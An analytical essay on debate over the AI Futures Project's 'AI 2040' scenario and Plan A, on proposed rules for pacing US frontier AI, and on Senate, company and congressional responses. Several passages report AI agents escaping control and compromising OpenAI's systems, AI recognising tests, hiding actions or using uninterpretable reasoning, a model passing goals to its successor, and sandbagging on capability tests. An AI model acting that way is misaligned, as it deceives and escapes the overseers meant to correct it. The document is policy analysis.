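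The readership of *AI 2040* is hard to compare with that of *AI 2027* because the summer's main coverage gave no figure for the newer work. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it spread more widely than the team had expected. According to thezvi, critics had faulted *AI 2027* for offering no practical path forward. *AI 2040* offered one, and the complaints shifted to that proposal, though some critics repeated an old objection to putting a year in the title.

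### How opinion divided

Readers disagreed most about how capable AI will become. In Zvi Mowshowitz's survey, the journalist Timothy B. Lee called the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like him, who don't. Mowshowitz belongs to the first group, but he told sceptics that they should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. He agreed that adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence was not coming before 2050.

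Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said he did not know which side was right. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI was an ordinary technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He called their plan naive, but considered every other option "naive squared". He suggested that the two sides agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happened. Both sides could accept this bargain because each expects to be proved right.

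A self-described sceptic who read Alexander's introduction committed to supporting some international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10 percent a year, put more than 20 percent of workers out of a job, or posed a proven security threat on the scale of developing a bioweapon. Mowshowitz liked the idea of such commitments in theory but doubted that anyone would honour them, since people had crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation.

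Economic triggers would probably also come too late. Kokotajlo complained to 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If so, AI research would speed up before the rest of the economy. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, growth reaches 15 percent in 2030, the same year that superintelligence would have arrived without a deal in the *AI 2040* scenario. A useful list of triggers would therefore have to include how much of the leading companies' research AI is doing.

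People who want faster progress made two main arguments in thezvi's survey. Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, safe. This is a good argument against stopping early, and Plan A partly accepts it by raising AI to expert level before the long pause. Tabarrok also expects alignment to keep improving because customers want it. But customers can only push companies to fix faults they can see, and Plan A is most concerned with faults that a capable model would hide.

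The writer Ramez Naam thought the plan's restrictions violated "at minimum the spirit of" the constitutional amendments that protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He granted that the AI Futures Project meant to prevent authoritarianism, and said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control. Mowshowitz replied that Naam was comparing Plan A with a world in which AI races ahead and nothing goes badly wrong.

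Buterin pointed out that ways of stopping AI differ in whom they favour. Under Plan A's threat of mutual destruction, any of a few governments could shut down most of the world's new compute, but none could shut down its rivals' compute without losing its own. He considered this a big improvement on proposals that would let a few companies or governments cut off anyone they disliked.

Supporters of a full halt received Plan A more warmly than the accelerationists did. Soares called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, though he doubts it would work and prefers Plan S.

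Others supported the plan's aim but doubted it would succeed. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that on first reading he thought "too many low probability things have to go right". He had taken this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, but came to think the obvious conclusion was that the problem is really hard and "this is actually the sota plan" (state of the art). He no longer saw the long odds as a reason to dismiss the best plan available, though he did not say they had improved. Tyler John, who works on verification technology, had the same first reaction and still wanted "more nimble plans".

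John Wittle objected that people in the story treat the AI systems as hostile until the very end and then expect them to cooperate. Mowshowitz agreed that keeping this attitude would be a serious mistake, but thought governments could change it without changing the central strategy.

### Ngo on what the authors let themselves assume

Richard Ngo had worked part-time for the project over the previous year, mostly criticising drafts of the plan. The group paid him to write up his remaining objections for the launch, and he published them in an essay, *Selective Optimism*, which the group did not review beforehand.

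Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast, and argues that choosing how optimistic to make such a forecast is a political decision. Plan A promises "five centuries in five years" of progress during its pause. Ngo doubts that anybody wants this, even accelerationists, many of whom favour speed because they don't expect anything so extreme. He worries that the plan advocates faster progress and a faster handover than almost anyone endorses, which makes slower options look politically impossible and lets opponents say that even safety advocates want rapid change.

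This criticism is stronger than the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its replies. According to thezvi, the group would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story. A reader who took the scenario as a straightforward recommendation would therefore misunderstand the group's view of the most important step. The group has reasons for haste unrelated to American politics, since the deal could fail and a hidden project could catch up. But its own model has the hidden Chinese project reaching superintelligence in about 2044, which would leave up to four more years for the handover if the deal held.

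Ngo also disputes the assumption that the United States and China will race unless a treaty stops them. He expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and to make both governments cautious. Republicans fear censorship, Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs, and the Chinese Communist Party fears losing control of its population. He compares the reasoning in Plan A to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in Ngo's account reasoned his way to favouring a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union, although the two superpowers avoided nuclear war without one. Ngo thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of laws that each country already had.

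Mowshowitz dislikes talk of a race too, but thinks a scenario without it would strike most readers as unrealistic. Another critic in his survey said the plan took American hostility to China too lightly. Kokotajlo has since moved closer to Ngo's view on the order of events, telling Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come before the deal.

Ngo's last objection is to the speed of the takeoff. He thinks that if people ten or twenty years ago had seen today's AI test scores, they would have predicted a transformed world, with at least mass white-collar unemployment. That hasn't happened, and he wants anyone who forecasts a sudden jump in AI's power to explain why the gap between scores and effects won't persist. He expects control of AI to be about as important in 10 to 20 years as control of the American or Chinese armed forces is now, which would be very fast by historical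 standards but far slower than in the scenario.

Kokotajlo replied that he sympathized with Ngo's criticisms but denied that the team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically, pointing to years of published forecasts. He said he had overestimated AI's power to persuade people, but that AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had both exceeded what *AI 2027* predicted. He added that speeding up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. His record shows that the team has tested its views against events, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because revenue can grow quickly for years without the sudden jump that Ngo doubts.

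### Krier's nine objections and the authors' reply

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objected to the idea of a grand plan and to the use of a story. In the passages that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes, he contrasts such a plan with ordinary government strategies, which officials draft to keep their options open. He compares the scenario's disputed assumptions to "a highly leveraged bet" because they build on one another and are used to support drastic measures. He would rather let societies muddle through by trial and error, with precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He thinks the world would understand AI far less well today if it had paused AI at GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019.

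His main political objection is that the plan treats concentrated power as a problem with companies, then gives control to governments. He argues that the monitoring system is designed to catch countries breaking the deal and does little to stop a government from using it against its own people. He also thinks the plan depends too much on one picture of AI as a single being with drives of its own.

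The AI Futures Project replied on July 14 that the plan has no central planner and would spread power among more companies and countries. It argued that an American president can already commandeer a company or block its models with export controls, so monitoring data centres would mainly let the public and other countries see what the American government could see anyway. On GPT-2, it said it wants to pause only once AI is about as capable as people can safely control. It conceded that the story doesn't clearly separate description from recommendation, and that it doesn't love its proposed heavy tax on AI persuasion.

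The reply also accused Krier of a list of "false representations", and some readers thought it confused disagreement with dishonesty. One said it was too angry and made them think better of Krier. Two days later the authors apologised for the tone, softened the text and withdrew two items from the list, while keeping a public record of the changes. The current version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* no longer counts these statements as false representations:

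- A "cadre of elites" would decide which research to allow, cap the world's compute and robots, and create scarcity from which the state collects the income.
- The plan resembles what an AI safety organisation told Krier in 2018, which was to solve alignment and then hand the solution to the United Nations to put into practice everywhere.

The AI Futures Project still calls both statements misleading. It was right to withdraw the first accusation because, apart from the insult, the statement roughly describes Plan A's limits on research, compute and robots, and its fees for scarce permits. The comparison with 2018 is weaker, since Plan A has no world regulator and would leave private companies to work on alignment.

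In the discussion below the reply, one author acknowledged that Plan A would increase government involvement in AI, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly. That is a better answer than pointing to existing presidential powers. A president who seizes a company today faces political backlash and may lose in court, whereas monitoring equipment would be in place permanently. Publishing the research would help outsiders notice abuse but would not stop it.

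Krier and Plan A's authors are applying trial and error to different things. Plan A would give people years to experiment with each level of AI, as its authors say. But governments would have to commit to the treaty, the inspections and the limits before trying any of them on this scale, as Krier points out. The authors' position is closer to his than the dispute suggests. One of them, replying to another critic in the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, said that beyond openness and the threat to destroy compute, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case.

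### Whether a story is a fair test, and who should read it

Friedman argues that a scenario can't properly test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right that *AI 2040* can't show that a government would adopt Plan A, but it can still test what would happen if one did. Andy Masley, an early reviewer quoted by thezvi, had no firm view on the scenario's assumptions about alignment and economics, but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in its conclusions once he granted those assumptions. The authors say writing the story forced them to drop ideas they liked that contradicted other parts of it.

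The test would be fairer if the AI Futures Project did not also choose what goes wrong in its own plan. Kokotajlo's war games come closer, because other players make some of the decisions. Critics could also write the failures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who favour muddling through should describe what it would look like, year by year. Krier's objection to big plans doesn't excuse him from that, since describing muddling through need not commit any government to anything.

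Many readers could not tell who the story was for. In a forum thread about the scenario, a reader, huw, doubted that it would persuade people who spend their days on ordinary politics and neither know nor care what "acausal trade" is (a kind of bargaining between parties who can't communicate). Others replied that politicians' staff would read it, and that such work raises its authors' standing, so officials ask for their advice. A commenter elsewhere compared it to a choose-your-own-adventure game and guessed that its audience was the financial class. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, who liked the piece, joked in thezvi's survey that he would start his next draft bill with a novella set in Victorian London.

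The AI Futures Project had expected some of this reaction. According to Astral Codex Ten, it moved the material on space out of the main text because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. In September it added a one-page summary for policymakers, which suggests that it still thought the full scenario was too demanding for busy officials. But one page can't show how the steps fit together, so the full scenario is probably most useful to the staff and researchers whose job is to find where a policy would fail.

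## What can be done before there is a treaty

In the Plan A scenario, the treaty comes first and serious regulation of American companies comes later. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published on August 5, 2026, less than a month after launching Plan A, suggests that the opposite order might be better. It proposes that Washington slow down American companies first, then try to turn its rules into an international agreement.

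The group was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the week before. The group takes "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a chosen level of ability. It spent most of a week on its proposals and says none is as well thought out as Plan A.

### Why America might slow down alone

The United States would risk losing its lead if it slowed down alone, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but it says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, and a stop would leave Chinese companies with nothing new to copy. Washington could lift the limits if China seemed about to pull ahead.

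Poor security is another reason to slow down. American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined foreign government, so if a company raced to build superhuman AI, Chinese spies might steal it almost immediately. If the company instead went more slowly and improved its security, America might have a larger lead by the time AI became superhuman.

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules would gain a year or so at most unless China also slowed down, while a treaty could gain years or even decades. The US government would also need to know how far ahead of China it was. Companies that wanted the limits lifted could nearly always find some evidence that China was catching up.

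Some parts of Plan A matter less in a domestic slowdown. The AI Futures Project would not make American companies publish all their research, because Chinese companies could use it without publishing anything in return. It also sees less need for a way to destroy data centres, because a short domestic slowdown would build up less unused compute.

### Four rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project describes four ways to pace AI development: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, a nine-month lag on the models used for research, and a ceiling on risk. It would start with the simplest and move towards those that are better but harder to run, using either the compute minimums or the lag, but not both. It thinks the government could require some form of pacing today with almost no preparation.

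The government could impose the pause by letting companies use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers and making them leave the rest idle. This would stop frontier training, but a company could still generate training data for later without breaking the rule. Its engineers could also keep making models more efficient, so the same chips would do more when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap, and might skip it if catastrophic abilities still seemed far enough away.

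Compute minimums would let some training continue. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making AI more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the figures.

A company could meet the 70 percent minimum dishonestly by selling compute to a friendly firm that used it to generate training data and sold the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. Either way, compute that officially served customers would help build the next model. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

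The safety minimum would be harder to enforce, because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. The group would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from research done with this compute, so that auditors wouldn't have to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, it might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group suggests starting at 5 percent, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on making AI more capable. The government would raise the minimum once the publication rules were working.

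Under the nine-month lag, companies could use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. In METR's November figures, the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest model can. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much could accept this rule, since it would have little effect if they are right.

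Auditors would have to decide what counts as using AI for research, and a company could describe a research agent's work as safety testing. The group would like to exempt testing and safety work, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. A company could also obey the rule but weaken its effect by giving an old model better tools and much more computing time. The group mentions limiting research models by measured ability instead of age, but companies might then train models to do badly on the tests.

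### A ceiling on risk

The group's preferred rule is a limit on risk, though it would need the most preparation. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period would lead to an AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and require every company to stay below the limit.

In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff from the automated coder to top-expert-level AI lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover. The assessors think regulation could reduce that risk to about 40 percent while America stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates a risk limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

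That limit works only if takeoff lasts 18 months. Three companies at 1 percent a month would have a combined risk of about 42 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the target. If regulation stretched takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, and the government would have to lower the limit to less than 0.6 percent to keep the total near 40 percent. A limit on the risk of each increase in ability might therefore work better than a monthly one.

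Even a 1 percent risk is extraordinarily high. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Yet it thinks companies might find it extremely hard to get the risk that low, because they would need plans for a model that turned out more capable than expected or tried to gain unmonitored access to its own data centre.

A company could appear to comply by writing such plans without meaning to follow them, or by training its models to look safe. It would also press the assessors for lower estimates, and bias in an assessor's judgement would be hard to prove. Governments could also abuse the system by treating a company they disliked more harshly than its competitors. This is a realistic concern, since Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced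 models "with few rules or transparency".

The group accepts these dangers because fixed compute shares slow AI at the wrong time. Most of the delay comes while AI is still fairly weak, but extra months are more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety. A ceiling on risk would also reward a company for choosing a safer design. For example, a company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have a strong reason to withdraw the model instead of just training the next one more slowly.

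Compute minimums still look like the better place to start. They would apply equally to every company, and auditors can measure compute more reliably than they can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate to do

The one-page policy summary of Plan A appeared on September 9. On September 30, Kokotajlo recommended two immediate steps to a Senate subcommittee, both of which the United States could take without China.

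Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said that several groups of AI agents had gone out of control at OpenAI, and that at least one had seriously compromised the company's own systems. METR was allowed to investigate only one of these incidents and had six days on the premises. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

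Kokotajlo also warned that such incidents would become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking, so they may be able to hide what they have done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how soon AI might communicate in a way people couldn't clearly interpret. He answered "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen some such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

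Kokotajlo's second recommendation was to use less compute for AI research. Estimates suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their compute for it, and he gave 10 percent as an example of a better share. The companies could use the rest for safety research and useful products, and charge customers less.

A cut from 50 percent to 10 percent is fivefold. If a tenfold cut slows an intelligence explosion sixfold, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and smaller cuts follow the same pattern, a fivefold cut slows it about 3.5 times (6^0.7). The table also includes this calculation for the compute minimums in the August post, which would officially leave companies 5 percent for making AI more capable.

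| Compute that makes AI more capable | How this could happen | Cut from 50% | Times slower | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Companies follow the August rule and no safety research makes AI more capable | 10 times | 6 | 3.5–8 |
| 10% | Kokotajlo's example, or the August rule with the side effects its authors expect | 5 times | 3.5 | 2.4–4.3 |
| 30% | Companies use all the safety compute to make AI more capable | 1.7 times | 1.5 | 1.3–1.6 |

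The August post assumes that safety research would advance AI capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute would, so the post's rule would slow progress about as much as Kokotajlo's example. The publication rules matter a great deal because most of the slowdown would disappear if companies misused the whole safety share.

The figure of 3.5 is only a rough guide. The original estimate is for an intelligence explosion, when AI does most of the research, and may not apply while people still do much of it. The calculation also assumes that a company's total compute stays constant. If the total doubled every year, 10 percent of it would equal half of today's total in a little over two years, so the government would have to keep lowering the share or limit the absolute amount.

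China would also limit how long America could keep the cut in place. At 3.5 times slower, American companies would make only about five months of ordinary progress in about 17 months, leaving them a year behind their normal schedule. If domestic rules can gain only a year, the government could not keep research at 10 percent through a whole takeoff unless China slowed down too. It would do better to save the deepest cuts for the most dangerous stage.

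The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all endorsed pacing, but Kokotajlo said that none had meaningfully done it. If they did, he said, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. Outsiders could check for that slowdown to catch a company that obeyed a compute rule without slowing down, but only if they could see its internal progress.

Senators disagreed about China. According to Liu, Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that America would fall behind if China did not impose similar limits, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate without controls. Gallego has a good point about agents that cause public trouble, but Beijing could control those and still push its companies to do research as fast as possible.

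The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested holding companies strictly liable when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, because criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face one. It could do little to prevent a takeover, since there might be no courts afterward to enforce it.

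### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should begin around when the automated coder arrives, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now. Some think strong limits would clearly be good today, while others expect them to make little difference or help only slightly.

Early limits would mostly delay the automated coder and add less time to the more dangerous period after it. They could also use up some of America's lead. But a government that waits for the automated coder before imposing limits may wait too long, because companies could pass more dangerous milestones before everybody agrees that it has arrived.

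All the members support trying moderate limits now, so that officials and auditors can learn how to run stricter ones. They especially want companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to published safety research. The government could also choose auditors in advance and negotiate their access, and companies could start disclosing safety incidents and how they divide their compute. These trials seem worthwhile even for someone who doubts the group's forecasts, since they would cost far less than a pause and the government could easily end them.

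The AI Futures Project thinks some of its proposed rules might work if state governments imposed them or companies agreed on them among themselves. But an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress.

### What still needs research

Larsen's list of further work begins with his request for rival scenarios. He named four plans that might compete with Plan A:

- **Plan S:** an indefinite halt, which different versions would end once people had made enough progress on alignment, built lie detectors, copied human minds into computers or made people more intelligent.
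- **Domestic-first Plan A:** long domestic regulation that reduces the risk of takeover to an acceptable level, followed by a treaty if one is still needed.
- **GPU arms control:** treaties that limit how many AI chips countries may own or add, like past limits on weapons.
- **CERN for AI:** a single international project, named after the European physics laboratory, with all other projects kept well behind it.

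He also wants scenarios that change one part of Plan A, for example by limiting chips instead of algorithms, and scenarios for worse plans that governments might find easier to adopt. The scenarios for worse plans would be especially useful because a government unwilling to sign Plan A will probably choose something weaker, and nobody has studied in comparable depth which weaker plans would still help.

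Larsen then asks for the design of a regulator that would judge evidence well and resist capture by the companies it supervises. Its staff would need good incentives, and people already in power would have to see some advantage in creating it. These aims conflict, since the companies and politicians best placed to set up a regulator may want one they can influence. Compute minimums would reduce the problem by giving officials less discretion, but a ceiling on risk would bring the problem back.

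The rest of the government would also be under great strain. Larsen expects industry to have tens of trillions of dollars at stake in avoiding regulation, and an angry public to demand more of it. He thinks such a period could allow reforms that aren't feasible today. His examples range from making it easier to hire technical experts to amending the Constitution.

Larsen wants further research on hidden projects and verification tools, and admits that the team has no economists and built only a "relatively scrappy" model of the economy. He would like to know how fast robots could multiply in practice, and how AI companies' profits and valuations would differ under Plans A, D and S. He also lists several parts of Plan A that remain unfinished:

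- **Persuasion:** Plan A would limit AI's power to persuade people, but somebody has to define the difference between helping a person learn and convincing them that you are right.
- **Defence:** the scenario has about $100 trillion to spend in the mid-2030s on protection against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and other threats, but no detailed plan for spending it.
- **Robots:** officials can compare chips by their operations per second, but robots have no such natural measure, which makes it hard to cap them.
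- **Weapons:** if America and China ban extremely powerful AI weapons, a country that secretly builds them could gain an advantage. If they don't, an arms race could destroy the planet.
- **Politics:** Larsen asks how China's leaders would see the deal, how often comparable agreements have failed, and whether a version that is easier to pass would keep most of the benefits.

The AI Futures Project has begun some of this work. Its August post covers domestic regulation, but it proposes rules rather than telling the year-by-year story Larsen asked for. Lifland's proposal for audited compute reports and Dean and Larsen's work on reallocating compute develop the same idea. Others have worked on related questions, though not necessarily by following the list. Kimpson tested a way to detect training from a chip's power supply, and Goldstein and Salib examined the terms China might accept.

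Larsen said the group was considering fairly large cash prizes for useful research. His questions about regulators and weaker plans seem the most urgent, because governments could use the answers within a year or two, while a budget for the mid-2030s can wait.

### What AI companies have moved towards

Support for slowing AI grew quickly after July, but the record does not show that Plan A caused this. The clearest influence was on the AI Futures Project itself, which wrote its August post because of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

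The open letter's first signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the time thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called it the most important open letter in years.

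The letter asks for less than the August post does. Reece (2026) quotes it as saying that society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories want the American government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown, but they do not ask it to slow anything yet. According to Axios, they also acknowledge that no company can realistically slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) dates the essay to September 12, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents could do together. He worried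 that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Plan A was not among the reasons he gave.

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
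3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

This is close to the order in the August post, which also puts domestic action before a global agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The August rules would be hard to enforce without evaluators inside companies, though evaluators alone would not slow a company down. Amodei defines pacing more cautiously, saying it does not require companies to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project doubts that domestic rules alone could gain more than about one year.

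Amodei's second step may conflict with competition law, because companies that agree to limit their products can look like a cartel. A contributor to Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A law that set the limits would avoid much of this problem, because companies could obey it without making a private agreement. This is a strong practical reason to start with domestic regulation.

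OpenAI made its own proposals in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted the industry to measure its limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

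This is the closest of the companies' proposals to Plan A's shared ceiling on ability. But it starts with an agreement among companies, while Plan A relies on governments that inspect each other. Perplexity also has a serious weakness as a measure, because a company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at research without making it better at predicting text. The AI Futures Project would use a combined score from many tests, some of them secret. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the company wants conditions on progress rather than an early halt.

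### What Congress has done

One reader of Larsen's list asked whether Plan A's supporters meant to persuade Donald Trump or wait for the 2028 election. The supporters could also try to persuade Congress to pass domestic rules.

The strictest measure is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced by early September. It would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

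*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on September 4 that neither this bill nor any other recent AI bill was advancing. The Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six, and members were busy with the budget, the war with Iran and the November elections. Irwin saw some chance that Congress would attach national security measures to its annual defence bill. Irwin also found no sign that any committee was planning a hearing on the Hugging Face attack, but the Senate subcommittee held one less than four weeks later. Congress can evidently take up AI quickly, though holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law.

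Policy organisations have suggested more modest steps. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 recommendations that they consider unlikely to cause regret. The report recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. This would keep a treaty possible without committing anyone to sign one.

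The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* recommends a special committee drawn from both houses. It could gather expertise now scattered across Congress, but lawmakers would first have to create it, and it would then need time to draft a law. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, ten months before Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder.
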